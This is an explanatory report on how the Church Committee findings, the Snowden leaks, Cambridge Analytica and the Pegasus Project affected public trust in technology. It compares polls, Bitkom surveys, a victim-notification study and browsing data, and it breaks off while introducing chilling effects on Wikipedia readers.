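# How Surveillance Scandals Changed Public Trust in Technology, and What That Implies for AI Oversight

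## Which surveillance scandals matter here, and what did each reveal?

A surveillance scandal begins when the public learns that a government or company has been collecting information about people in secret or in ways they had not agreed to. Most of the evidence on how these scandals affect public trust in technology comes from Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency (NSA) in June 2013 and the Cambridge Analytica affair at Facebook in March 2018. The US Senate's investigation of the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976 and the exposure of the phone spyware Pegasus in July 2021 provide further comparisons.

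These cases now matter for AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People type their illnesses, quarrels and work problems into these companies' products, and governments are deciding who should oversee the companies and how. If one of them had a scandal, the earlier cases would be the closest available guide to how the public might respond.

### The Church Committee, 1975–1976

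In 1975 the Senate set up a select committee under Senator Frank Church to examine US intelligence agencies. The Church Committee's volume on domestic spying, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), reported that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files at its headquarters alone, 65,000 of them opened in 1972. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 first-class letters between 1953 and 1973 and used them to compile an index of almost 1.5 million names. The NSA had obtained millions of private telegrams between 1947 and 1975 through a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies.

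Many of the people in the files had broken no law. The FBI investigated the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years over possible Communist connections, although a report from the first year had suggested otherwise. Every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's let agencies handle what was essentially political intelligence, and some asked for it. The committee also blamed Congress for seldom asking how the agencies spent their money. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, the public had known nothing about some of the programmes, including the NSA's SHAMROCK and MINARET, which monitored messages entering and leaving the country.

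The revelations came from one branch of government examining another. In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence. The same court approved the programmes that Snowden made public 35 years later.

### Snowden, June 2013

On 5 June 2013 the British newspaper *The Guardian* published the first article based on classified documents leaked by Snowden, an NSA contractor. Within days the public had learned of two programmes. People often conflated them in public debate, but they worked differently, and reviewers reached very different conclusions about them.

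The bulk phone records programme collected nearly all the call records of certain US telephone companies, which covered the calls of most Americans. The fullest account is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent bipartisan agency within the US executive branch. A secret court order, renewed about every 90 days, required the companies to send the NSA new records daily. Each record held the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but nothing the callers said. Data that describes a communication without its content is called metadata.

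The NSA kept the records for five years. Analysts could initially access them only by searching from a starting number, or "seed", after one of 22 designated officials found a reasonable, articulable suspicion that the seed was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then see every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, suspicion about one seed would let the analyst reach a million numbers at the third step alone (100 × 100 × 100).

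Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the programme's legal basis, allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to an investigation. PCLOB concluded that the programme did not fit that description, because the records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them and the section gave the NSA no power to collect anything. The board also could not identify any threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Two of its five members wrote separate statements. The board saw no evidence of bad faith or misconduct, and judges had repeatedly approved the programme. The public discovered that officials and judges had privately read a public law to mean something its text did not suggest.

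PRISM gave the NSA the content of messages. It rests on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government target foreigners it reasonably believes are outside the United States. According to PCLOB's second report, of July 2014, the government sends a US internet company an identifier, such as a target's email address, and the company must hand over the messages sent to or from it. Once a year the court approves the categories of intelligence sought and the rules for choosing targets, but the government does not tell it who the targets are. The digital rights group EFF (2014) cited a figure of 117,675 PRISM targets as of 5 April 2013. Messages that Americans send to these targets may also be collected, and the government could not tell the board how often this happened. Even so, the board judged that the law clearly authorised PRISM and that Section 702 surveillance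 had helped disrupt specific terrorist plots.

PRISM nevertheless did the companies great harm because of how the public first heard about it. The leaked NSA slides described collection "directly from the servers" of Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, AOL, Skype, YouTube and Apple. *Apple denies feeding customer secrets to a U.S. spy agency* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2013) reprinted that list along with Apple's reply: "We have never heard of PRISM." Apple added that it gave no agency direct access to its servers and that any agency wanting customer data needed a court order. *Internet Companies Deny Offering Government Access to Customer Data* (Phillip, Martinez and Stern, 2013) reported that other companies also denied routinely giving direct access.

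PCLOB's later account makes the denials easier to interpret. The companies delivered messages from particular accounts under legal compulsion and did not give the NSA free access to their servers. But no judge had signed an order naming the customer, which is what most readers would have taken "court order" to mean. A company could therefore describe its servers accurately and still leave its customers with the wrong idea. Those customers had given their messages and photographs to Google or Facebook and had no dealings with the NSA, but the government could obtain that data through the company, whether the company cooperated willingly or only because it had to.

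### Cambridge Analytica, March 2018

The next scandal involved a political consultancy rather than an intelligence agency. In March 2018 the British newspaper The Observer reported that the consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had used data from millions of Facebook profiles to build a system that profiled US voters and targeted them with political advertisements. The newspaper's source, Christopher Wylie, had worked with a Cambridge University academic to obtain the data.

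The academic, Aleksandr Kogan, ran a personality quiz as a Facebook app. According to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, the app paid people a small fee to answer questions, then collected their "likes" and those of their Facebook friends, who had never seen the quiz. Almost half the users at first refused to share their profile information. The app then began to display a promise that it would not download their names or anything else identifiable, but it still collected their Facebook user IDs. Kogan and the consultancy used the data to train an algorithm that produced personality scores, and matched the scores to voter records. Facebook had announced in April 2014 that it would end apps' access to friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year, and Kogan's app collected the data in the summer of 2014.

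Early reports put the number of affected Facebook users at about 50 million, but on 4 April 2018 the company raised the figure to as many as 87 million (Segarra, 2018). TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook* quotes the company calling this its best estimate of the maximum. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that some 300,000 people had used the app, so up to about 290 people were exposed for each person who took the quiz. The data that Kogan then shared with Cambridge Analytica's group covered about 30 million US voters, according to the ICO's closing letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020).

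That letter also weakened the claim that the firm had secretly swung elections. The regulator's staff reviewed 700 terabytes of seized material and found mostly standard methods and freely available software. Some of the firm's employees doubted its public claims. Its models' predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data. The Facebook data covered US voters, so it could not have been used in the Brexit referendum, and the regulator could not establish which campaign, if any, had used specific parts of it.

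The evidence that Facebook had misled its users was much firmer. *The Observer* reported that the company had known of the harvesting by late 2015 and did not alert the people affected. The FTC (2019) charged that Facebook had violated a 2012 order by sharing data about users' friends with outside apps, even when those friends had chosen more restrictive privacy settings. Facebook paid $5 billion to settle the charges.

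### The Pegasus Project, July 2021

Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. A client can install it on a smartphone remotely, without the owner touching anything. The client can then switch on the microphone and camera and read messages, including those in encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. On 18 July 2021, more than 80 journalists from 17 media organisations, coordinated by the Paris non-profit Forbidden Stories, began publishing findings from a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. According to Forbidden Stories' *About the Pegasus Project* (2021), NSO's clients had selected these numbers for surveillance since 2016. At least 180 belonged to journalists, and others belonged to lawyers, human rights defenders, diplomats and several heads of state.

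A number on the list does not prove that anyone hacked the phone. Amnesty International's technicians confirmed an infection or an attempted one on 37 phones, which is strong evidence that clients used Pegasus against people who were neither criminals nor terrorists. It cannot show how many of the 50,000 were spied on, because the technicians could examine only a small number of phones and did not choose them at random. NSO called the reporting a "misleading interpretation" of data that it said had no bearing on its customers' targets.

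NSO also disputed its responsibility, long maintaining that it only supplied the spyware and that its government clients operated it. In December 2024 a US court rejected this defence in a suit by WhatsApp and held NSO directly responsible for how Pegasus operated, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp takes NSO Group back to court for violating its spyware ban*. A jury awarded damages in 2025 and the judge banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp; NSO has appealed, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). In June 2026 WhatsApp accused NSO of breaking the ban, Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026) reports.

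### Whom each scandal discredited

| Scandal | When the surveillance took place | How the public learned of it | Whom it discredited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church Committee | 1940s to 1970s | Senate investigation, 1975–1976 | The state |
| Snowden | Phone records from 2001, PRISM from 2007 | Contractor's leak, June 2013 | The state acting through companies |
| Cambridge Analytica | 2014 | Whistleblower and newspapers, March 2018 | A company alone (Facebook, with the consultancy that used its data) |
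| Pegasus Project | From 2016 | Leaked list of numbers, July 2021 | A vendor selling to states |

The table simplifies who was blamed in each case. The telegraph companies of the 1940s secretly did much of what the phone companies did after 2001, yet the Senate directed its criticism at the agencies. The Pegasus revelations damaged the governments that bought the spyware as well as the firm that made it. Some of the journalists' sources accused the Israeli defence ministry of pressing NSO to accept Saudi Arabia as a client, while the company's lawyer denied that it took government direction on customers. Still, the main target of blame differs from case to case, which will matter later when considering who should oversee AI developers and whether security agencies should have a part in it.

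### Trust, and how to tell whether a scandal lowered it

Trust is a belief that an institution is competent and keeps its word, and an institution can fail at one without failing at the other. PCLOB thought the NSA had run the phone records programme in good faith but that the programme had achieved very little. According to the FTC, Facebook failed at both, because it generally did not screen developers before giving them access to user data and it misdescribed what its privacy settings did.

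People can also trust one firm, such as Apple, while distrusting another, and hold different views of the technology industry as a whole and of the government. The PRISM slides named nine companies, which gave people a reason to doubt the industry, while the Cambridge Analytica scandal mainly implicated one firm, Facebook. Survey questions that don't separate these views can hide a scandal's effect or suggest one that didn't occur. For example, the Pew Research Center's *How Americans have viewed government surveillance and privacy since Snowden leaks* (2018) reports that in 2016 about half of Americans were at least somewhat confident that the federal government could protect their data, while about 70% of mobile phone owners had that confidence in phone manufacturers.

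A trust shock is a sudden public revelation that gives many people at once a reason to trust an institution less. Whether trust then fell has to be measured separately. The shock dates from when the public found out, often years after the conduct began. The telegram collection, for example, had run for 28 years. The Snowden, Cambridge Analytica and Pegasus revelations each have a specific date. The Church Committee's findings emerged over more than a year, soon after Watergate had forced Nixon from office, so their effect on trust is much harder to isolate.

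Comparing trust before and after a scandal is misleading when something else happened in the same months. Pew's researchers note that major data breaches at companies and in government followed the Snowden leaks. In December 2013, for instance, the US retailer Target disclosed the theft of some 40 million customers' card details. In 2016, 49% of Americans told Pew that their personal data were less secure than five years earlier, but that period included both the leaks and the breaches, so the survey answer can't separate their effects. Changes in behaviour are also hard to attribute. Facebook restricted outside apps' access to data in the same announcement that raised its estimate of affected users to 87 million, so a later fall in the data flowing to apps could reflect the new rules as easily as users' caution.

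Researchers have two main ways around this. An interrupted time series uses many measurements before and after the scandal and compares both the level and the trend, so that a decline already under way is not mistaken for the scandal's effect. This method cannot separate that effect from the effect of another event in the same week. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that the scandal affected with the change in a group that it did not. If trust fell by ten points in the affected group and six in the other, the estimated effect is a four-point drop, provided that trust would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. After Snowden's disclosures, unaffected people were hard to find because the story made headlines around the world. If the comparison group has also heard the news, the effect will usually look smaller than it was.

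## How much trust was lost, and how long did the loss last?

Surveys taken after the Snowden and Cambridge Analytica scandals show losses of trust of very different sizes. American disapproval of the NSA's data collection rose by six percentage points in seven months. In Germany, the share of internet users who thought their data was unsafe online rose by 31 points between 2011 and 2014, and in 2021 it was still well above its 2011 level. After Cambridge Analytica, one pollster found that the share of Americans who believed Facebook was committed to privacy had fallen by 52 points, while another found no change in trust in well-known companies. Much of this variation comes from the topics and wording of the questions.

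### American opinion of the NSA

Pollsters could not ask about the programmes while they were secret, so the American record starts a few days after the first *Guardian* article. Support for surveillance did not collapse in those first days. *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013), a Pew Research Center survey run with the Washington Post from 6 to 9 June, found that 56% of Americans called tracking phone records an acceptable way to investigate terrorism and 41% called it unacceptable. Opinion on monitoring email and other online activity had hardly changed since 2002.

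Public support for the government's surveillance eroded over the months after June 2013. In a Pew Research Center (2013) poll from 12 to 16 June, 48% approved of the government collecting phone and internet data as part of anti-terrorism efforts and 47% disapproved. In July, 50% approved and 44% disapproved, according to Business Insider's *Public Support For The Government's Surveillance Programs Depends On How You Word* (2013). By January 2014, Pew found 53% disapproving. With samples of about 1,500, chance can produce a gap of nearly four points between two polls. The July dip in disapproval may therefore be noise, but the later rise to 53% probably isn't.

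Snowden may not have caused all of that rise. Barack Obama's approval rating fell from 49% in mid-June 2013 to 43% in January 2014, according to Pew Research Center's *January 2014 Political Survey* (2014), and people who turned against the president may have turned against his programme too. The leaks may also have lowered his rating. Journalists at the time partly blamed them for the fall, along with two other controversies, as Katie Brown noted in August 2013 on a University of Michigan blog. Obama's announcement of changes to the NSA's collection in January 2014 did little to reassure people, because few had heard much about it. In Pew Research Center's *Obama's NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014), half the respondents had heard nothing about his proposals and another 41% only a little.

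Americans also disagreed about the leaks. Days after the first stories, 49% told Pew that the leaks served the public interest and 44% that they harmed it. Among adults under 30, 60% thought they served it. Yet 54% of the public wanted the government to prosecute the leaker. Pew also found that 70% believed the government used the data for purposes beyond fighting terrorism, and 27% thought it had listened to their calls or read their emails. Both suspicions were about as common in 2017, years after the news coverage had faded.

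Trust in the federal government as a whole is a poor measure of the effect of Snowden's leaks. In 2014 only 18% of adults told Pew that they could trust Washington to do what is right always or most of the time, but that trust had been declining since the early 2000s. Brown made the same point using the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey in which any fall after the leaks would fit a decline already under way.

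After the scandal, people seem to have trusted technology companies more than the government. In Pew's 2016 survey, Americans had more confidence in phone manufacturers than in the federal government. Two-thirds of online adults trusted their email providers to protect their data, while 28% of Americans had no confidence at all in the government. Apple and several of the largest email providers had appeared on the PRISM slides three years earlier. There is no comparable survey from before June 2013, so nobody can tell whether the companies lost trust and regained it or never lost much.

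### Wording and party

Other American pollsters got very different answers in the same weeks. Rasmussen found that only 26% of likely voters favoured the government secretly collecting phone records and 59% opposed it, according to Techdirt's *Majority Of Americans Okay With NSA Dragnet… Or, Wait, Not Okay*. Rasmussen specified in its question that the records were collected whether or not there was any suspicion of wrongdoing. Pew, which found 56% acceptance, mentioned secret court orders and an effort to investigate terrorism. Pew also interviewed adults in general rather than likely voters.

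In July 2013, Pew Research Center ran an experiment on 2,002 adults to test how the description of a government surveillance programme affected support for it. Different groups heard descriptions that varied in whether the government collected content or only metadata, whether it monitored calls or emails, whether courts had approved the programme and whether it was part of anti-terrorism efforts. Lincoln Daily News (2013) reported that mentioning court approval or anti-terrorism raised support, but that no version won a majority.

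British polls show how much question wording can change results within days. *UK Public Opinion Review* (Cable, 2015) covers 38 polls taken in the two years after the leaks, including two by YouGov about David Miranda, the partner of *Guardian* journalist Glenn Greenwald. Police had held Miranda at Heathrow Airport under terrorism law while he was carrying material connected with the Snowden stories. On 21 August 2013, 44% thought the detention an inappropriate use of the law and 37% thought it appropriate. One answer option included the statement that he "wasn't engaged in terrorism". Two days later, YouGov published a question explaining that ministers believed his material could damage national security, and 46% said the police were right while 36% said they were wrong.

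That swing is larger than the whole change Pew measured in seven months. A single poll is therefore weak evidence of how much trust people lost after a scandal, and polls can be safely compared only when a pollster repeats the same question. YouGov repeated a question in Britain about the balance between security and privacy. In mid-June 2013, 42% wanted to give the security forces more powers even if privacy suffered, but by the end of August only 31% did. The leaks may explain part of the fall. However, the June poll came three weeks after two Islamist extremists murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in London, so fear of terrorism may also have been receding.

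British worries about online privacy had other sources too. In January 2014, 60% of respondents told Ipsos MORI that they were more concerned about their online privacy than a year earlier. Asked what had contributed, 60% named companies sharing their data and 20% named reports of government surveillance. A year later, 33% said their worry had grown. Concern was rising more slowly, but people had not necessarily stopped worrying, because the question covered only change over the past year.

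Party loyalty matters as well as question wording. In January 2006, after the press had revealed warrantless wiretapping under George W. Bush, 61% of Democrats called NSA surveillance unacceptable. In June 2013, under Obama, 64% of Democrats called it acceptable, and Republicans had moved in the opposite direction, according to The Christian Post's *Poll: Dem/GOP Views of NSA Surveillance Shift Based Upon Who Is Prez*. Washington Monthly's *Changing attitudes in how we think about surveillance* (2013) pointed out that the 2006 question described listening without court approval to people suspected of involvement in terrorism, while the 2013 question described court orders covering millions of Americans. But members of both parties heard the same question in each poll, so the new wording alone is unlikely to have pushed them in opposite directions.

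The parties also changed sides on whether the press should report on secret anti-terrorism programmes. In May 2006 most Democrats supported such reporting and most Republicans opposed it, but both had shifted by July 2013, according to Pew Research Center (2013). The national averages did not show these partisan shifts, because overall acceptance of NSA surveillance changed little, from 51% in 2006 to 56% in 2013. For many partisans, then, distrust of government surveillance lasted only until their own party won the White House. But it need not disappear completely. In January 2014 Republicans disapproved of the NSA's programmes more than Democrats did, according to *Americans Oppose NSA Programs—And Want Snowden Prosecuted* (Wittes, 2014), but disapproval among the public as a whole had grown under the same president.

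### Germany, 2011 to 2021

The German digital industry association Bitkom surveyed internet users about trust before the leaks and for years afterwards. In 2011, 46% of them had little or no trust in businesses to handle their personal data online. By July 2013, the figure was 55% (Bitkom, 2013). Mistrust of the state rose twice as much, from 40% to 58%. The two surveys were more than two years apart, so other events could have contributed to both increases.

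Germans' mistrust of the state rose from 58% to 68% between July and November 2013, and their mistrust of business rose almost as much, from 55% to 64%, according to survey figures that Bitkom's president gave in a speech (Kempf, 2014). During those months, Germans learned that US intelligence had apparently monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. One plausible reason that businesses also lost trust is that the leaks had shown companies handing customers' data to the state, but the surveys did not ask why people's trust had changed. Kempf thought the affair had confirmed an unease that many people already felt.

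Bitkom also asked people how safe they thought their personal data were online. The figures come from Holz's *Sicherheit und Vertrauen im Internet* (2016) and Bitkom's *Datensicherheit im Internet* (2021).

| Survey | Data unsafe | Data safe |
|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | 55% | 41% |
| July 2013 | 66% | 29% |
| November 2013 | 80% | 16% |
| May 2014 | 86% | 13% |
| September 2015 | 80% | 18% |
| July 2016 | 77% | 21% |
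| January 2021 (published) | 68% | 29% |

The low point came almost a year after the first leaks. By 2021, the share of people who thought their data was safe had regained 16 of the 28 points it had lost since 2011. This is the strongest evidence that a surveillance scandal can lower confidence for years, although Snowden's leaks may not explain the whole remaining gap of 12 points. Data breaches continued after 2013, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal followed in 2018. People may also have become warier because they put more of their lives online.

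German trust in the United States as a partner also fell sharply, and part of that decline, too, came before the leaks. It was 76% in November 2009, according to DW's *Germans lose trust in US* (2013). The Local's *German trust in US plunges amid spy claims* (2013) reports a further fall from 65% before Snowden's disclosures to 49% in a poll of 1,005 people in the first days of July 2013. Trust in Britain, which was also accused of spying on the German government, fell from 80% to 50% over the four years to late 2013.

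### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

The most dramatic figures come from the Ponemon Institute, a Michigan research group that has asked people since 2011 whether they agree that "Facebook is committed to protecting the privacy of my personal information." Agreement rose from 67% in 2011 to 79% in 2017, then fell to 27% of 3,000 respondents in the week after Christopher Wylie's revelations, according to Business Insider's *Trust in Facebook has spectacularly nosedived after its enormous data breach* (2018). It was 28% after Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April, according to The Mercury News' *Survey finds public trust in Facebook plummeted after Cambridge Analytical scandal* (2018). The share who wanted the government to regulate Facebook and other internet platforms rose from 40% to 54%.

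The market research firm Mintel (2018) found no drop in trust. In February 2018, a month before the scandal, 47% of US adults trusted well-known companies to keep their personal data secure and 26% trusted lesser-known ones. Both figures were the same in May.

The two results are compatible because Ponemon and Mintel asked about different things. Someone can conclude that Facebook is careless with its users' data and still trust a bank or a supermarket. Ponemon also asked about Facebook's commitment, meaning whether the company keeps its word, while Mintel asked about security, which is closer to competence. Kogan's app had used access that Facebook granted, so the affair gave people good reason to doubt Facebook's intentions and much less reason to doubt other companies' security.

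Timing may account for some of the gap. Ponemon ran its survey in the week of the heaviest coverage, and Mintel ran its survey two months later. The samples may also have differed. *The Mercury News* described Ponemon's respondents as Americans, while Business Insider described them as users. A survey of all adults includes people who never joined Facebook or had already left, and their opinion of the company may have been low to begin with.

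Ponemon's starting figure of 79% is also hard to reconcile with other polls. eMarketer's *Trust Social Networks with Your Data?* reports surveys by Rad Campaign in which 57% of Americans online had little or no trust in social networks in 2014, 53% in 2016 and 61% in May 2018. In these surveys, most people already distrusted social networks before the scandal, and distrust rose by eight points over the two years that included it. Fox News' *Trust in Facebook plummets after Cambridge Analytica scandal, Zuckerberg testimony* reports Larry Ponemon's explanation for the size of the fall, which was that users had put Facebook on "such a high pedestal". A simpler possible explanation is that people tend to agree with a favourable statement when they have no reason to object, and in 2018 they had one. The scandal surely reduced trust in Facebook, but the 52-point fall probably overstates how many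 people changed a settled opinion.

Trust also appears to have fallen in Germany, but by less. According to Bitkom, trust in social networks to handle personal data fell from 15% in 2017 to 10% in a later survey of 1,027 internet users, apparently from 2018. Trust in the state fell by four points in the same survey, to 29%, although the state had no part in the scandal. In relative terms, trust fell by a third for social networks and by about an eighth for the state.

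Evidence on the following year is thinner. In January 2019 nearly a quarter of American account holders were extremely or very concerned about how much personal information Facebook collected, and Consumer Reports (2019) concluded that trust in the platform had clearly declined since the scandal. Its two surveys used identical methods and random phone samples of about 2,000 adults each, according to its *Social Media Survey* (2019). But the first took place in May 2018, two months after the story broke, so neither measured trust before the scandal. Facebook's own survey found that the share of Europeans confident about their online privacy had risen by eight points since its 2018 edition, Business Insider (2019) reported. The EU's new privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in May 2018 and may account for some of that rise.

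### Users who learned that their data had been taken

All these polls are simple before-and-after comparisons. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* (Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues, 2026) used a comparison group instead. On 9 April 2018, Facebook began telling users whether Kogan's app had taken their data. Until then, any of them might have been affected. The notices divided them into victims and non-victims, who had all lived through the same news.

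The researchers recruited American Facebook users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They ran one survey on 7 and 8 April, before the notifications, and another from 24 to 27 April, after asking each person to look up whether they were a victim. Excluding those who failed attention checks, 380 people completed both rounds. Of these, 104 (27%) were victims, close to the 31.5% among all US Facebook users.

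The researchers measured trust by asking people how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with statements such as that Facebook is honest and trustworthy. Victims' average trust fell by 0.22 points, from 3.61 to 3.39, while non-victims' trust rose by 0.01. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore a loss of 0.23 points from learning that one was a victim. To judge the size of this loss, the researchers divided it by the standard deviation of people's answers before the notification, which measures how widely the answers varied. This gave an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.17. They counted 0.15 as small and 0.36 as medium.

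| Measure (scale of 1 to 7) | Victims, before and after | Non-victims, before and after | Effect of being a victim | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Facebook | 3.61 → 3.39 | 3.65 → 3.66 | −0.23 | −0.17 |
| Belief that Facebook had failed its obligations | 4.63 → 4.75 | 4.68 → 4.21 | +0.58 | 0.36 |
| Anger and frustration at Facebook | 3.80 → 3.79 | 3.66 → 3.24 | +0.41 | 0.23 |
| Feeling of belonging on Facebook | 4.52 → 4.24 | 4.33 → 4.42 | −0.36 | −0.27 |
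| Intention to keep using Facebook | 4.78 → 4.65 | 4.74 → 4.84 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The largest effect in the table arose mainly because people who learned that they were safe became less critical of Facebook. Victims were about as convinced in late April as in early April that Facebook had failed them. Anger followed the same pattern, but victims' reported trust did fall.

Real victims reacted much less than people in experiments who only imagine a breach. In the online appendix to the Facebook study, the researchers estimated that a breach in an earlier experiment about a fictitious bank lowered trust by 0.80 to 0.85 standard deviations, four to five times the effect in their own study. The comparison is rough because they had to assume some of the figures behind that estimate. The earlier experiment also compared a breached company with one that had not been breached, while the Facebook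 study compared victims and non-victims at the same company.

With only two rounds of surveys, the researchers could not test whether trust would have changed equally in both groups without the notification. The groups also differed slightly, because people with more Facebook friends were more likely to have a friend who took the quiz, which was enough to make them victims. When the researchers matched victims to non-victims with similar numbers of friends, the effect on trust was almost unchanged, at 0.24 points. The loss was 0.30 points among people who spent more hours on Facebook and 0.16 among lighter users, the latter too small to distinguish from chance.

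Six months later, from 2 to 9 November 2018, the researchers surveyed the same people again, and 183 gave usable answers, including 52 victims. Among these 183, victims had lost 0.29 points of trust relative to non-victims in late April. By November the estimated difference was 0.11 points in the victims' favour, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error, from about −0.20 to +0.42, excludes a loss as large as April's, so the evidence that the effect on trust faded is reasonably good. The evidence is weaker for the belief that Facebook had failed its obligations, where the estimate was still 0.31 and the margin of error includes the original 0.58. The researchers took no readings between late April and November, so we can't tell when in that period trust recovered.

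The closing of the gap also does not mean that Facebook had won back the trust it lost in March. The first survey took place three weeks after the scandal broke, when average trust was already below the midpoint of the scale. In November both groups trusted Facebook about as much as they had in that first survey. The victims had recovered from the news that their own data were involved, but the study did not measure how much trust Facebook had already lost among all its users because of the scandal.

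In an experiment to find out why such attitudes soften, Schlackl and colleagues asked 653 people to imagine receiving a breach notice from a fictitious network called SocialNet. Some read that most of their friends used only SocialNet, which would make it hard to leave. Others read that their friends were spread over several networks. Those who would find it hard to leave trusted SocialNet more from the start, by 0.45 points, which fits the idea that people play down a grievance when they cannot act on it. In a second survey, three or ten days later, those who could leave easily were less angry and more willing to stay, while the others had hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people who keep using a service conclude from their own behaviour that they don't mind the breach very much. However, trust did not recover in either group, and the experiment recorded no actual behaviour that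 could be used to check this explanation.

The researchers also interviewed 21 victims about a year after the breach. All but one intended to keep using Facebook, and one said they would leave for any competitor with even 30% of Facebook's users. Many of those who reported no lasting change in trust had trusted Facebook little before the breach. They regarded the loss of privacy as a trade-off for a free service that kept them in touch with friends.

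## Did people change what they did online?

After Snowden's disclosures, about a third of the Americans who had heard of the surveillance programmes told pollsters they had done something to shield themselves. Records of what people did online show much smaller changes, most of which faded within weeks. The main exception is Wikipedia, where views of articles about terrorism fell in June 2013 and were lower on average over the following 15 months. Experts on opposite sides of a lawsuit have disagreed about how much of that fall the leaks caused.

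### What people said they did

Between November 2014 and January 2015, Pew Research Center asked 475 American adults about the surveillance programmes, and 87% had heard of them. Of that group, 34% (about 30% of all adults) said they had done something to keep their information from the government, and 25% (about 22% of all adults) said they had changed how they used technology a great deal or somewhat. *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018) lists the kinds of step that counted: changing privacy settings, using social media less, avoiding certain apps, talking more in person and avoiding certain words online. Someone who once changed a setting therefore counted the same as someone who gave up social media.

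Writers reported similar changes. In October 2013, the writers' organisation PEN American Center surveyed 520 American writers. Of these, 24% said they had deliberately avoided certain topics in phone calls or emails, and 16% had avoided web searches or websites on subjects that might look suspicious. Writers have more reason than most people to research such subjects, so these figures are weak evidence about the general public.

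The security specialist Bruce Schneier made the largest estimate, that 706 million people in 24 countries had taken steps to protect their privacy and security because of what Snowden revealed. He used a late 2014 survey of 23,376 internet users in those countries, which the polling firm Ipsos conducted for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. It found that 60% had heard of Snowden and that 39% of those had taken such steps. Schneier's *Over 700 Million People Taking Steps to Avoid NSA Surveillance* (2014) applied each country's answers to its online population. In Indonesia, for example, 17% of 250 million people used the internet, 64% of them had heard of Snowden and 62% of those had taken steps, which makes about 17 million people.

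The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on what people meant by "steps". Changing a password would have counted, though it would have done nothing to stop the NSA. People also tend to give pollsters answers that make them look careful, and they may say a famous event led them to do something they would have done anyway. In July 2013, a month after the first leaks, 86% of Americans told Pew that they had tried to make their digital footprints less visible. Most of them had probably started before the Snowden leaks, and they were hiding from many others besides the government.

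### Searches, browsing and privacy tools

Detecting a reaction that lasts only a few weeks requires daily records, which surveys like these do not provide. In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, Preibusch (2015) used such records to compare American web use in the three weeks before 6 June 2013 with use in the 30 weeks that followed. He counted searches on Microsoft's Bing, visits to web pages, and users of two tools that hide who is browsing, Tor (which passes traffic through several relays) and Anonymox (a Firefox add-on).

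| Behaviour | Largest early change | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Searching Bing for "privacy" | +0.003 percentage points of users | No sustained rise |
| Visiting pages about surveillance | +250% | Back to the old level by week five |
| Visiting pages about privacy | +4% | Up to 13% below the old level |
| Visiting Microsoft's privacy statement | +12% | Stayed above the old level |
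| Using Tor | +10%, in weeks three to five only | No sustained growth from the leaks |
| Using Anonymox | No rise beyond the existing trend | Growth continued as before |
| Opening the privacy settings in Internet Explorer | +2.8 percentage points | No further significant rise |

The 10% rise in Tor use amounted to at most 15,000 extra people. In September 2013, cybercriminals misusing the network quadrupled its user numbers. Anonymox more than doubled its users during 2013, to over 200,000, but it was already growing before the leaks. The growth of both tools that year therefore cannot all be credited to Snowden. Visits to Microsoft's privacy statement stayed high, but Preibusch had no comparable figures for the previous year and could not rule out a seasonal pattern.

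The public was interested in the story, especially in Snowden himself. Visits to pages about him rose about a hundredfold and stayed high. But at their peaks, searches for "Snowden" and "NSA" each came from about 0.4% of Bing users, while more than 2% searched for the newborn Prince George on 23 July. Searches for "privacy" rose most in the 19th and 28th weeks, by 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points, when the media reported that Facebook had removed a privacy setting and that Google had removed privacy features from Gmail and Android. Those changes affected products people used every day, which may be why they drew more searches for "privacy" than the leaks had.

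The lack of reaction wasn't due to too little news. By the 30th week, the daily share of new web documents that mentioned Snowden was about 18 times what it was on 6 June.

Preibusch's data could have missed some of the reaction. He measured shares of Bing's users, so anyone who left Bing because Microsoft was on the PRISM slides dropped out of the figures. His browsing data came from people who had agreed to share their history, and they probably worried less about privacy than others did. But he also cites evidence that Bing appealed more than its rivals to people who care about privacy, which would mean the small increases he found were overestimates. The search engine DuckDuckGo, which advertises its privacy, attributed a rise in its daily queries to PRISM but published no count of users.

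A more basic limit is that most of these measures track interest in privacy or the use of tools to protect it, so they would not capture someone who wanted to read about car bombs and decided against it.

### Wikipedia readers

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful reading, searching or speaking because they think someone is watching. The effect is hard to observe because choosing not to open a page leaves no record, so it can only show up as a fall in the total number of readers.

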